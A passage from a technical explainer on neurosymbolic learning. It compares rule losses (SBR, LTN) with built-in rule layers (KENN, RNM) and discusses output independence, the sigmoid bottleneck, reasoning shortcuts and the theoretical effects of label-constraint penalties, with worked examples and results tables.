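Real papers rarely share all their words, so a large network can satisfy the rule on its training papers by memorising a suitable topic for each one, even though it cannot represent the rule. The rule loss also acts on unlabelled test papers if they and their citations are present during training, so they can benefit too. But the citations of a paper that arrives later have no effect on the scores the network gives it, which is why SBR needs its correction step.

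Instead of using a correction step, one can change the input, for example by giving the network the average topic scores of the papers that each paper cites. The network can then represent functions that use the citations, and training with the rule loss can find one.

### Outputs that cannot share a doubt

The output layer can impose another limit that extra weights do not remove. Suppose a blurred photograph shows either a dog or a cushion, with equal probability. A sensible belief assigns probability 0.5 to "dog and animal", 0.5 to "neither" and 0 to "dog but not animal", so it satisfies the dog rule completely.

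A network with two separate sigmoid outputs cannot express the belief that a photograph is equally likely to show a dog or no animal at all. It can set both Dog (d) and Animal (a) to 0.5, but it cannot represent the link between them. If we treat the outputs as independent probabilities, "dog but not animal" has probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The product form of the rule gives the same penalty, d(1 − a) = 0.25. This penalty disappears only if d = 0 or a = 1, so the network can fully satisfy the rule only by becoming certain that there is no dog or that there is an animal, even though the photograph doesn't justify either conclusion.

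"Exactly one of A and B" is stricter. With independent probabilities a and b, the rule fails when both are true or both are false, so the probability of failure is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Neither term can be negative, so the total is zero only if both terms are. The first requires a = 0 or b = 0, and the second requires a = 1 or b = 1. The only solutions for (a, b) are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a total of zero requires complete certainty in both outputs.

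Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024) prove the general version in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*. Independent outputs guarantee a rule if and only if the outputs that are certain make the rule true, whatever values the others take. Their running example is a traffic light that must never show red and green together. A probability of 0 for red guarantees this rule, much as a Dog score of 0 guarantees the dog rule.

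They also compared two small models of the traffic light, both of which initially and wrongly assigned probability 0.7 to the two lights being on together. The first passed two numbers through sigmoids, and after training it always predicted with certainty that one particular light was off. The second passed four numbers, one for each combination of lights, through a softmax. It removed the forbidden combination and ended with varied distributions over the other three, although these still tended towards certainty.

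The most general solution is to have one output per combination, but the number of outputs grows quickly. Replacing 20 yes-or-no outputs this way would take 2²⁰ outputs, or more than a million. This is one reason most systems keep the outputs independent.

The limit also depends on the choice of fuzzy operators. LTN's product operators give "exactly one of A and B" a truth degree of 1 only when one score is 1 and the other is 0, as above. With the Łukasiewicz operators, any scores with a + b = 1 satisfy the rule fully, including 0.5 and 0.5, so the rule loss does not push the network towards certainty. Scores of 0.5 and 0.5 still don't express the linked belief, because independent probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 break the rule half the time.

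Predictions are easier to keep consistent when people read them as plain labels. If the network scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.4, and anything above 0.5 counts as true, the labels obey "exactly one" even though the network is not certain. Choosing the class with the highest softmax score guarantees this for any number of classes, but training offers no such guarantee for other rules. Ledaguenel, Hudelot and Khouadjia (2024), in *Improving Neural-based Classification with Logical Background Knowledge*, point out that sigmoids never reach exactly 0 or 1, so every combination of labels keeps some probability, even forbidden ones. They instead choose the most probable combination that obeys the rules at prediction time, which guarantees consistent labels and keeps any prediction that was already right.

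Researchers disagree about how much the independence of the outputs matters in practice. Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, trained a network on the traffic-light rule, using an image of a handwritten 1 for a light that is on and a 0 for one that is off. They did not see the drift towards arbitrary certainty, which they attribute to training only on examples that obey the rule. Their own training also included examples labelled as breaking it.

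Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, reply that the examples in that experiment determine which image means "on", so certainty is correct there. They use a task where the meanings remain ambiguous. The network sees two images of digits, each a 0 or a 1, and learns only whether the digits differ. Swapping the meanings of 0 and 1 explains every example equally well, so a well-calibrated network would give each image a score of 0.5. For two different digits, it should put probability 0.5 on (0, 1) and 0.5 on (1, 0). Independent outputs with scores of 0.5 instead put 0.25 on each of the four combinations, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), so the correct answer, "different", gets a probability of only 0.5.

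A larger network with independent scores would fail in the same way. Van Krieken and colleagues allow the scores to be any function of the images, and such scores still cannot represent the linked belief. A network with one output for each of the four combinations did learn this belief when trained with a loss designed to spread probability evenly over the valid combinations.

The two results are compatible. Independent outputs are sufficient when the input and the training examples together determine every output, but they fail when a rule links outputs that remain uncertain. Missing inputs often cause this uncertainty, and the 2025 paper gives the example of a self-driving car with part of its view blocked.

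### A final layer that is too narrow

Even if certainty is appropriate, the network may be unable to produce some combinations of labels. Each output is usually a weighted sum of the units in the last hidden layer, plus a constant, passed through a sigmoid. Van Krieken and colleagues (2024) note that the network loses further expressive power when this layer has fewer units than the network has outputs. Grivas, Vergari and Lopez studied this effect as the "sigmoid bottleneck".

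In the extreme case, a single unit with value h feeds three outputs. Output i is true when wᵢh + bᵢ is positive. As h increases, each sum crosses zero at most once, so each output changes truth value at most once. The three outputs can therefore take at most four of the eight possible combinations of truth values.

Suppose we add the rule "exactly one of the three is true" and the data contain all three classes. Each class needs its own range of h, so one range must lie between the other two. As h increases, the output for that middle class has to change twice, from false to true and back to false. The network can therefore represent at most two of the classes correctly, even if the layers before h contain millions of weights.

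Adding a second unit solves this problem. The values of the two units form a plane, each output divides it with a straight line, and three lines can cut off the three corners of a triangle, one for each class. Replacing the sigmoids with a softmax works even with a single unit, because each class only needs the highest score somewhere along h, and three straight lines can each be the highest over a different range of h.

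In general, n outputs fed by d units can produce at most

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

combinations, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 20 outputs and 5 units, this is 21,700 out of 1,048,576, or about 2 per cent. A network can still satisfy its rules if the combinations that the data require are among the reachable ones. If one of them is not, a rule loss can't add it, and neither can more weights in the earlier layers.

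## What changes when the rules are built into the network instead?

Daniele and Serafini's own method, KENN, adds functions to the hypothesis space instead of ranking the ones already there. It trains the original network, which they call the base network, together with the layer that corrects the scores.

### One correction for each rule

KENN accepts rules written as clauses. A clause is a list of statements, called literals, joined by "or", and each literal may start with "not". The dog rule has two literals, "not a dog" and "an animal". Clauses cannot express "there exists", so KENN cannot use rules such as "everyone has a friend", which LTN can.

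The layer adjusts preactivations, the numbers that the base network produces just before the sigmoid. A preactivation of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and negating a statement reverses the sign of its preactivation. Because the sigmoid is applied after the adjustment, the final scores stay between 0 and 1, and the same adjustment changes an uncertain score more than a confident one.

To make a clause truer, KENN mainly raises the literal that is already closest to true. The Gödel "or" takes the larger of its inputs, so raising the highest literal is the cheapest way to increase it. Daniele and Serafini prove that no smaller change does as well. However, raising only one literal would ignore another that is almost as high, and the choice between them has no derivative. KENN therefore divides the correction with a softmax:

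change to literal i = w · exp(vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)

Here vᵢ is the preactivation of literal i and w is the rule strength. The changes add up to w, and each literal's share is proportional to its odds of being true. The table applies the dog rule to the terrier with w = 2.

| | Dog | Animal |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Preactivation | 1.386 | −0.847 |
| Preactivation of the literal | −1.386 ("not a dog") | −0.847 ("an animal") |
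| Share of the correction | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| New preactivation | 0.649 | 0.416 |
| Final score | 0.66 | 0.60 |

In the product form, the rule's truth degree rises from 0.44 to 0.74. As with the rule loss, part of the correction lowers the Dog score, although the photograph shows a dog. For a teapot with a low Dog score and an Animal score near 0, almost the whole correction lowers the Dog score, so the Animal score stays near 0.

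The correction is limited. If the base network gives Dog 0.99 and Animal 0.01, a strength of 2 moves the scores only to 0.97 and 0.03. KENN therefore brings the scores closer to satisfying a rule but doesn't guarantee that they will, unlike semantic conditioning, which rules out every forbidden combination of outputs.

KENN has no rule loss. It learns each rule's strength from the labels, along with the network weights. If the terrier's labels are "dog" and "animal", the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to w is −0.37 at w = 0, so training raises the strength. If the labels were "dog" and "not an animal", the slope would be +0.26, and the strength would stay at 0, its lowest permitted value. A rule that the labels contradict often enough therefore ends up with strength 0 and has no effect.

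### Exclusive-or with four clauses

KENN can make a network without a hidden layer compute exclusive-or by adding four clauses, one for each combination of inputs. It also treats the known inputs as literals, with a preactivation of 500 for true and −500 for false.

For any pair of inputs, three of the clauses contain a true input literal, which receives nearly all of the correction. KENN discards changes to the inputs, so these clauses have almost no effect. In the remaining clause, both input literals are false, so the correction goes to the output y. The final scores below assume the base network's weights are all zero and every rule strength is 10.

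| x₁, x₂ | Clause that acts on y | Effect on y | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | x₁ or x₂ or not y | Lowers it | 0.00005 |
| 0, 1 | x₁ or not x₂ or y | Raises it | 0.99995 |
| 1, 0 | not x₁ or x₂ or y | Raises it | 0.99995 |
| 1, 1 | not x₁ or not x₂ or not y | Lowers it | 0.00005 |

The network with two hidden units reached the same scores using nine adjustable numbers instead of seven. The example shows that the added layer enlarges the hypothesis space, but the base network contributes nothing to the answer, because the four clauses are a truth table for exclusive-or and the layer looks up the answer in it.

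Each strength also affects only one row of the table. If the training data contain labels for only three rows, the strength for the fourth keeps its starting value, because no label depends on it. A rule loss can act on the unlabelled row directly, provided the network can represent the answer.

### Rules that share a predicate

KENN computes the correction for each clause separately and adds them up. This is fast, but corrections can cancel. For example, the clauses "A or B" and "not B, or C" together imply "A or C". Suppose the base network scores A and C at 0.2 and B at 0.5. If each clause raised only its highest-scoring literal, "A or B" would raise B and "not B, or C" would lower it. If the clauses had equal strength, the two corrections would cancel, and "A or C" would remain mostly false.

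Daniele and Serafini call this a collision. For two such clauses and a base network with random outputs, they calculate that the probability of a collision is 1/6, or 1/30 if both clauses have three literals. They treat these figures as upper bounds for any base network that does at least as well as chance. That does not follow, because a network that is accurate overall can still be unsure about B, as in the example above.

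*Knowledge Enhanced Neural Networks for relational domains* (Daniele and Serafini, 2022) addresses collisions by stacking several of these layers. This works because the softmax gives A and C a larger share of each correction as their scores rise. In the example, with strengths of 2, they get a fifth of each correction in the first layer, which raises them from 0.2 to 0.27 while the changes to B cancel. They reach 0.39 after two layers and 0.58 after three.

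### Which base networks benefit?

Daniele and Serafini say that KENN typically does not work well with a network that can already satisfy the rules, because it adds no bias towards satisfying them. Setting every rule's strength to zero recovers the original network, so with KENN's layer added, the network can still represent every function it could before. If the base network can fit all the labels, there is little reason for training to raise the strengths.

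This reasoning applies to the training data. A large network may fit every label and still break the rules on new photographs, where any rule strength that KENN has learned will help. The base network and the KENN layer also start training together, so a rule's strength can grow before the base network has fitted the labels. The base network's capacity alone therefore does not determine how much the layer adds.

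In *Knowledge Enhanced Graph Neural Networks*, Werner, Layaïda and colleagues (2023) take the opposite view of what makes a good base. They attach KENN's layers to graph neural networks, in which each layer combines an object's numbers with those of the objects linked to it. In the original KENN, information about links enters only through the rules. In their system, both the graph neural network and KENN's layers can use the links, which they see as an advantage. They apply it to three collections of linked papers and to data from Flickr, a photo-sharing site.

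Daniele and Serafini's converse implies that the rule "linked papers share a topic" should improve a graph network less than it improves a network given only words. But this comparison would not isolate the effect of capacity, because the graph network also receives facts the other lacks. A cleaner test would keep the inputs the same and vary only the size of the base network.

### Learned and fixed rule strengths

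Much of the case for KENN rests on its ability to learn the strengths of its rules. Not every method that builds rules into a network does this. Daniele and Serafini mention one by Tao Li and Vivek Srikumar that leaves the designer to set the strengths.

SBR cannot learn its rule strengths λ by gradient descent on its loss function. The loss contains λ(1 − Φ), whose slope with respect to λ is 1 − Φ. This is never negative, so training would lower λ to zero even for a good rule. The designer has to choose λ, usually by trying several values on held-out data.

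Marra, Giannini and colleagues (2019) learn the rules' strengths together with the network weights in *Integrating Learning and Reasoning with Deep Logic Models*. Their model computes final truth degrees that stay close to the network's scores while satisfying the rules, and compares how well these degrees and the labels satisfy each rule. If the model's degrees satisfy a rule more than the labels do, the rule's strength falls and can become negative.

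Marra, Diligenti and colleagues (2020), in *Relational Neural Machines*, develop this approach further. A Relational Neural Machine (RNM) defines a probability for every combination of true and false outputs. The probability grows with the network's scores for the outputs that are true and with the number of cases that satisfy each rule, multiplied by the rule's strength. To predict, the system searches for the most probable combination. If it treats the cases as independent, the best strength has a formula:

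λ = log(s / (1 − s)) − log(n₊ / n₋)

Here s is the share of cases in the data that satisfy the rule, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of truth combinations that satisfy it and break it. For the dog rule, n₊ = 3 and n₋ = 1. If the rule holds for 95 per cent of the photographs, its strength is log 19 − log 3 = 1.85. At 75 per cent, which is what random truth values would give, the strength is 0.

The formula also counts cases that satisfy the rule automatically. Suppose 5 per cent of the photographs show dogs and none of these dogs is labelled as an animal. The rule is then false for every dog, but it holds for the other 95 per cent of the photographs and gets a strength of 1.85. The designer can avoid this by counting only the cases that meet the rule's condition.

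The RNM paper describes LTN and SBR as special cases of an RNM with fixed rule strengths. It calls this a major disadvantage, since designers rarely know in advance how far to trust each rule. The researchers tested learned strengths on 50 images of handwritten digits with links between them, using a rule that linked images show consecutive digits. They made a growing share of the links wrong. When every link was right, RNM classified all the test images correctly. When only about 10 per cent were right, which is no better than chance, it matched a network without the rule. The test didn't include a fixed strength, so it shows that RNM can ignore a useless rule but not how much accuracy a well-chosen fixed strength would have lost.

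LTN's nearest equivalent is the extra symbol that Badreddine and colleagues suggest joining to a formula with "and". They propose it in a comparison with Lyrics, a language for writing SBR rules with fixed strengths, not in reply to the RNM paper. Training would push the symbol towards 1, just as it would push λ to 0. Neither measures how well the rule agrees with the labels, whereas KENN's strengths do, because they change the predictions that the label loss evaluates.

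In KENN, Daniele and Serafini treat rules as prior beliefs that the data may overturn. Badreddine and colleagues point out that KENN therefore gives priority to the data when the two conflict, whereas LTN is trained to satisfy both as far as possible. KENN's approach suits a rule of thumb such as "papers cite papers on the same topic". It is riskier when the rule is certain and the labels contain mistakes, because training can then weaken the rule.

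### Rules that LTN puts in the architecture

LTN, too, enforces some rules through the network's structure instead of the loss. As in the iris example, it uses a softmax when it groups unlabelled points into four clusters. The knowledge base for that task includes "every point belongs to a cluster" and "nearby points belong to the same cluster", but no formula requiring that the clusters do not overlap. Badreddine and colleagues explain that the softmax is meant to enforce exclusivity, not to produce probabilities.

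An LTN designer can also define one predicate in terms of others, for example "P holds if Q and R hold, or if S holds". The networks for Q, R and S then become parts of the network for P. The definition holds for every setting of the weights and needs no rule strength.

Building rules into the network works for exclusive classes and definitions because they allow no exceptions and have a simple form. A softmax cannot express a rule about linked objects, such as the one about citations.

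### Sorting papers by topic

The main comparison between SBR and KENN uses Citeseer, the collection of research papers described in the previous section. It has 3,312 papers and 4,732 citations. (Daniele and Serafini's 2020 paper gives 4,732 as the number of papers, apparently by mistake.) The task is to assign each paper to one of six topics: agents, artificial intelligence, databases, information retrieval, machine learning and human-computer interaction. There is one rule for each topic, which in the case of databases reads

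∀x ∀y DB(x) ∧ Cite(x, y) → DB(y)

The base network has three hidden layers of 50 units and a softmax output, and its only input is the words in each paper. KENN's added layer receives the citations. If a paper with a database preactivation of 2 cites one with a preactivation of 0.5, the rule, at a strength of 1, raises the cited paper's preactivation by 0.92 and lowers the citing paper's by 0.08. KENN adds up these changes over all of a paper's citations. The theory behind the layer assumes sigmoid outputs, so only the experiment supports using it with a softmax here.

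The researchers trained on between 10 and 90 per cent of the papers, in two settings. In the inductive setting, the training and test papers are separate collections, without the citations between them. In the transductive setting, all the papers and citations are available during training, but not the test papers' labels.

The figures for SBR and RNM come from the RNM paper and are averages over ten random samples of the data. Daniele and Serafini found that such averages changed a lot from one set of ten to the next, so they ran KENN 500 times for each amount of training data. The table shows the gain in accuracy over the same network without rules, in percentage points.

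| Papers used for training | SBR, inductive | RNM, inductive | KENN, inductive | SBR, transductive | RNM, transductive | KENN, transductive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 6.3 | 6.8 | 10.8 |
| 25% | 0.8 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 1.9 | 3.4 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.1 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 5.4 | 5.4 | 4.9 |

One of the published figures for the inductive setting with 10 per cent of the papers is wrong. Daniele and Serafini give an accuracy of 54.4 per cent without rules and 60.1 per cent with KENN, a difference of 5.7 points, but they report a gain of 4.8. Averaging cannot explain this, because the average of the 500 gains must equal the difference between the two averages. The 54.4 also appears in the transductive results, where the subtraction is correct, so the error is probably in the 60.1 or the 4.8.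 KENN's gain is larger than RNM's whichever figure is wrong.

### Why SBR's gain depends on the setting

SBR gains less than one point in the inductive setting and more than five in the transductive one. In the inductive setting, the rule loss acts on papers that mostly have labels already, so it adds little information. The network still does not receive a test paper's citations as input, and SBR's correction step can use only citations between test papers, which have no labels.

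In the transductive setting, the rule loss also covers the test papers and their citations. If an unlabelled paper cites a labelled database paper, the loss pushes the unlabelled paper's score towards databases. The network can learn to produce that score from the paper's words.

KENN also gains more in this setting. Its label loss depends on the scores of unlabelled papers, because the layer uses those scores to correct the scores of linked labelled papers. Daniele and Serafini acknowledge that KENN then behaves somewhat like SBR and LTN, as training favours solutions that satisfy the rules. This qualifies their statement that KENN adds no bias towards the rules.

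RNM and KENN also lack citations to labelled papers in the inductive setting, so this does not explain why SBR trails them there. Daniele and Serafini suggest that learned rule strengths make the difference. The RNM paper gives the same explanation, noting that some research communities cite their own topic more than others do. Its experiments set SBR's strengths using a validation set of 10 per cent of the training data, which is only about 33 papers when training uses a tenth of the collection.

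KENN's learned rule strengths seem to follow the data. Daniele and Serafini plotted them against how often linked training papers shared a topic, for each of the six topics in each of the 500 runs. Topics with more consistent citations tended to have higher strengths, especially when there was more training data. The rule for the artificial intelligence topic held only about half the time, and its strength varied more between runs.

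They also say that the gains of KENN and RNM shrink as training data grows because a network with enough examples learns the rule by itself. In the inductive setting there may be a simpler reason. When 90 per cent of the papers are used for training, only 47 citations, about 1 per cent of the total, connect two test papers, so the rule has almost nothing to act on. In the transductive setting, where citations between training and test papers also count, RNM's gain falls only from 6.8 to 5.4 points.

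### What the comparison leaves open

The two sets of results also start from different baselines. With 10 per cent of the papers in the inductive setting, the plain network reached 64.5 per cent accuracy in the RNM paper and 54.4 per cent in Daniele and Serafini's. KENN's 60.1 per cent is lower than the RNM paper's result without any rules. A weaker baseline also leaves more room to improve. With 10 per cent in the transductive setting, KENN gained 10.8 points and RNM 6.8, but the gap is smaller when measured by the share of baseline errors removed, which was 24 per cent for KENN and 19 per cent for RNM.

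Daniele and Serafini measure KENN's own gain precisely, and it cannot plausibly be due to chance. They conclude that the data are not sufficient to rank the three methods in the transductive setting. In the inductive setting, they consider SBR's shortfall too large to be due to the choice of papers alone, but they had no measure of how much SBR's results varied.

Even if the shortfall is real, its cause is unclear. KENN differs from SBR in learning its rule strengths, having the rules inside the model, and training the whole system together. A version of KENN with fixed rule strengths would show how much learning them contributes.

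The experiment does not test the capacity argument, because the base network always has three layers of 50 units. The network's main limitation is that it does not receive the citations, and adding units would not change that. The 2022 paper repeats the comparison with stacked layers, which improved KENN's accuracy. KENN matched or beat SBR and RNM in that comparison and trained much faster. This supports KENN as a practical method, but it doesn't show whether a larger network would have helped SBR.

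### Visual relationships

In a 2019 paper, Daniele and Serafini also compared KENN with LTN on a dataset of photographs in which a system must name the relationship between two objects, such as a person riding a horse. Both systems used rules that Ivan Donadello had written by hand for the task. Daniele and Serafini report that KENN outperformed LTN and beat the best earlier results, and that it did especially well on relationships missing from the training data. Their 2020 paper repeats the ranking without the scores, so it does not show how large the advantage was.

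They credit the learned rule strengths here too. That is plausible for hand-written rules about everyday scenes, since many such rules have exceptions. But KENN, unlike LTN, also applies its rules when it predicts, which could matter most for relationships absent from the training data.

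## If the network can express the rule, what can still go wrong?

Even if a network can represent a function that fits both the rules and the labels, training can still produce a different one. Sometimes the network gets stuck in a local minimum. It can also reach a low loss with an unintended function, which is harder to notice because the loss is as low as it would be after successful training.

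### A rule that holds because its condition never does

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, removed every label for the digit 6 from a set of handwritten digits and gave the network a rule instead: if an image turned upside down shows a 9, the image itself shows a 6. Without the rule, the network recognised no sixes, but it classified about 73 per cent of upside-down sixes as 9. The rule's condition was therefore already true for most sixes, and the rule loss only had to raise the score for 6.

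Take the rule "if an image turned upside down is a 9, then the original is a 6". "If A then B" is true whenever A is false, so a network that never calls an upside-down image a 9 satisfies the rule without learning what a 6 looks like. Every existing method tested lowered the score for 9 instead of raising the score for 6.

LTN was not in that comparison, but *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) repeated the test and included it. The table gives percentages from both comparisons. Semantic Loss is a rule loss that uses probabilities instead of truth degrees, DL2 is another rule loss, and DeepStochLog is a probabilistic logic-programming system.

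| Test | Method | Upside-down sixes not called 9 | Sixes recognised | Accuracy on all digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | No rule | 27.4 | 0.0 | 89.4 |
| Original | Semantic Loss | 97.0 | 0.0 | 85.5 |
| Original | DL2 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 89.3 |
| Original | Li and colleagues' method | 49.7 | 97.7 | 98.8 |
| Repeat | No rule | 33.0 | 0.0 | 88.4 |
| Repeat | LTN | 99.6 | 7.8 | 60.5 |
| Repeat | Li and colleagues' method | 96.9 | 0.0 | 83.5 |
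| Repeat | DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 | 97.0 |
| Repeat | Takemura and Inoue's method | 77.7 | 92.3 | 96.7 |

The network can represent the intended function, so limited capacity cannot explain the failures in the original test. The same kind of network reached 98.8 per cent with Li and colleagues' method, about as high as with a full set of labels.

The gradients probably explain this. All the labelled images show other digits, so the label loss pushes the score for 6 towards zero everywhere. If an upside-down six scores 0.73 for 9 and the upright image scores 0.001 for 6, the product form of the rule gives a gradient for the 9 logit about 270 times as large as the one for the 6 logit. Gradient descent therefore lowers the score for 9 long before it can raise the score for 6.

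Sixes and nines make up about a fifth of the images, so a network that misclassified all of them could still reach about 80 per cent accuracy. LTN reached only 60.5 per cent, so it also got worse at digits the rule does not mention.

Li and colleagues avoid the problem by adding a variable τ between 0 and 1 to each "or". For "not a 9, or a 6", the penalty is τ times the violation of the first part plus 1 − τ times the violation of the second. Training adjusts τ along with the network weights, so the method also learns which part of the rule to satisfy. They also replace the fixed rule strength with a quantity that training updates.

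In the repeat, however, this method recognised no sixes. Takemura and Inoue trained every system on 10,000 examples for only five epochs (passes through the data), which may be too few for τ to settle, but they did not test longer training. Their own method represents the rules as a matrix and penalises each violation with a cross-entropy loss. They credit its success to having one network output for each logical statement. But NeurASP, which also has one output per statement, recognised no sixes either, and they conclude that how a system optimises matters too.

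### Right answers from wrong concepts

A second kind of failure is the reasoning shortcut, in which a network gets every label right but gives the concepts behind the labels the wrong meanings. In the earlier example of two images that each show a 0 or a 1, the only label is the exclusive-or of the digits, meaning whether they differ. A network that classifies every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 still gets all the labels right.

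Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, count the solutions that fit the training labels as well as possible. They treat a trained network as a map α from the true concepts g to the concepts it outputs. The number of solutions is the number of maps α in A for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Here β gives the label that follows from a set of concepts, and A is the set of maps the network can represent. The formula assumes that each image determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the label. Every solution except the intended one is a shortcut.

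For exclusive-or with every combination of inputs in the training data, the formula gives these numbers of solutions:

| How the network produces the concepts | Two concepts | Three concepts |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs together, any combination of outputs | 16 | 65,536 |
| A separate network for each concept | 2 | 4 |
| The same network for every concept | 2 | 1 |

If the label is 1 when an odd number of concepts are true, and the same network predicts all of them, the only alternative to predicting them correctly is to flip every one. With three concepts, this changes the label, so no shortcut remains. With two, it leaves the label unchanged, so the shortcut remains even though the network is shared.

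In the formula, adding maps to A can add solutions but never remove any, so a larger hypothesis space can make shortcuts more available. If the architecture is unrestricted, the size of A grows exponentially with the number of concepts. The number of weights matters less here than which inputs the network can combine. A network that reads one image at a time gains no new shortcuts from extra layers once it can tell a 0 from a 1.

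Marconato and colleagues tested this on three-way exclusive-or and on the digit-addition task, with every combination of concepts in the training data. They trained LTN until they had 30 runs that fitted the labels almost perfectly. All 30 had learned a shortcut on both tasks. No run learned a shortcut when they restricted the network so that each output depended only on its own concept. LTN's usual formula for digit addition already imposes such a restriction, because the same digit predicate is applied to each image separately.

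They also show why LTN has the same shortcuts as DeepProbLog. If the network is certain of a set of concepts that leads to the right label, fuzzy logic gives the rule a truth degree of 1, even if the concepts are wrong. LTN's generalised mean for "there exists" can lower this truth degree, but in digit addition it does so equally for the intended solution and the shortcut. The argument relies only on fuzzy logic agreeing with ordinary logic at 0 and 1, so it also applies to SBR.

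### What removes a shortcut?

Restricting the network is not enough when the training data leave out some combinations. In one of Marconato and colleagues' tasks, training covers only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. A network can read even digits as odd and odd digits as even and still get every sum right. In a second task, the network predicts sums, products or both. The table shows LTN's F1 scores, and in every case the network reads each digit separately.

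| Task | Remedy | F1 on the labels | F1 on the digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even and odd pairs | None | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Even and odd pairs | Rebuild the image from the network's outputs | 76.3 | 0.0 |
| Even and odd pairs | Reward using all ten digits equally often | 81.9 | 53.9 |
| Even and odd pairs | Label some of the digits | 98.1 | 0.2 |
| Even and odd pairs | Label some digits and reward equal use | 98.2 | 98.6 |
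| Arithmetic | Sums only | 67.4 | 0.0 |
| Arithmetic | Products only | 98.1 | 78.1 |
| Arithmetic | Sums and products together | 98.3 | 98.3 |

Accuracy on the labels can be misleading, as in the first row, where it is 98.1 for the sums but accuracy on the digits is almost zero. Learning two tasks together works because a map must fit both, which leaves fewer solutions. However, it requires a second task that uses the same concepts, which many applications lack.

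A shortcut does harm when someone reuses the concepts. If the rule is to stop for a red light or a pedestrian, a car that classifies pedestrians as red lights always stops correctly. But if an ambulance uses the same network and is allowed to ignore red lights, it won't stop for pedestrians. On real driving scenes with 21 concepts, DeepProbLog had an F1 score of 71.4 for the car's actions and 39.4 for the concepts. Adding labels for the concepts raised the concept score to 60.5 and lowered the action score to 68.2.

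The review *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that choosing a different neurosymbolic architecture is not enough to avoid shortcuts, and that finding effective remedies without costly annotation remains an open problem. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that networks using prototypes learn better concepts from very few labels, on both artificial and driving tasks. Its theory assumes that the network's internal representations of the images form clusters. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) studies how to determine whether a set of rules allows shortcuts, and how much computation this takes, so that a designer could check before training.

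Low accuracy on the concepts does not always mean a shortcut. Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on the digits 0 to 4 with only four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three assignments of digits fit these sums, including one that reads 2 as 3, 3 as 2 and 4 as 3. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only the intended assignment, because it fixes the meaning of 2 and therefore of 3 and 4. Yet LTN recognised 19.1 per cent of the digits with the original sums, and its score did not change when the researchers added 0 + 2, or when they also added 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. A network would score about the same by calling every image the same digit. Takemura and Inoue describe the result as a failure to escape a shortcut, but a stuck run, like those LTN sometimes has in digit addition, seems more likely.

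### Photographs that the penalty never covered

Even a network with the right concepts may break a rule on new photographs, because the rule loss is an average over the photographs available in training. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues note that a rule loss of exactly zero in training may not stay zero on test data.

Wang, He and colleagues (2023) analyse the effect of a penalty theoretically in *On Regularization and Inference with Label Constraints*. They consider a classifier that chooses one label, with a rule that forbids some labels for each input. Let R be the average probability the classifier gives to wrong labels, and V the average probability it gives to forbidden ones. Training with rule strength λ minimises R + λV.

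With unlimited data, the penalty cannot reduce the error. Let f₀ be the classifier in the hypothesis space with the lowest R, f_λ the one with the lowest R + λV, and V_min the smallest violation in the space. Then

R(f₀) ≤ R(f_λ) ≤ R(f₀) + λ(V(f₀) − V_min)

The left side holds because f₀ has the lowest error. The right side holds because f_λ has the lowest total and its violation is at least V_min. If f₀ breaks the rule on 5 per cent of photographs when 1 per cent is achievable, a penalty strength of 2 can add up to 8 percentage points of error. The bias disappears when the most accurate classifier also breaks the rule least. This is roughly true if the rule is correct and the network can closely fit the true labels. A penalty can therefore increase error when the network has too little capacity, even if the rule is correct.

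The penalty helps when labels are limited. Because R is never above 1, the earlier bound on the rule loss keeps the chosen classifier's violation to at most V_min + 1/λ. The penalty therefore excludes every classifier that breaks the rule more than this, and the smaller set has a smaller generalisation gap, the difference between the error on the training examples and on new ones. The gap would shrink more with a rule that few classifiers satisfy. In Wang and colleagues' example of a linear classifier, the rule always excludes the same class, and with ten classes it reduces their bound on complexity by at most 2.6 per cent.

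Unlabelled photographs determine how well the penalty measures the violation. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every classifier in the space,

violation on new photographs ≤ violation on m unlabelled photographs + complexity + √(log(1/δ) / 2m)

For δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.039 with 1,000 photographs and 0.004 with 100,000. The complexity term measures how easily the hypothesis space can fit random noise on m examples, so richer networks need more unlabelled photographs for the same guarantee. The guarantee covers only the average over photographs from the same source.

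A correction at prediction time adjusts the model's outputs for the new photographs. Wang and colleagues prove that it can reduce a model's error if and only if the model violates the rule more than the true labels do. Suppose 5 per cent of the true labels are exceptions to a rule. Correction can help a classifier that gives forbidden labels an average probability of 10 per cent, but not one that gives them 3 per cent. If the rule has no exceptions, correction can help whenever the model violates it at all. The two methods work against each other, because a penalty discourages the violations that a correction could exploit. Wang and colleagues also give conditions under which the correction makes up for the penalty's bias.

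### How often do trained networks break their rules?

Measurements on driving videos show how little a rule loss can change. In *ROAD-R*, Giunchiglia, Stoian and colleagues (2022) wrote 243 rules for 22 videos in which each road user or traffic light can have any combination of 41 labels. One rule is that a traffic light cannot be red and green at once. They kept only rules that all the human annotations obey. About 5 million of the 2.2 trillion possible label combinations satisfy every rule.

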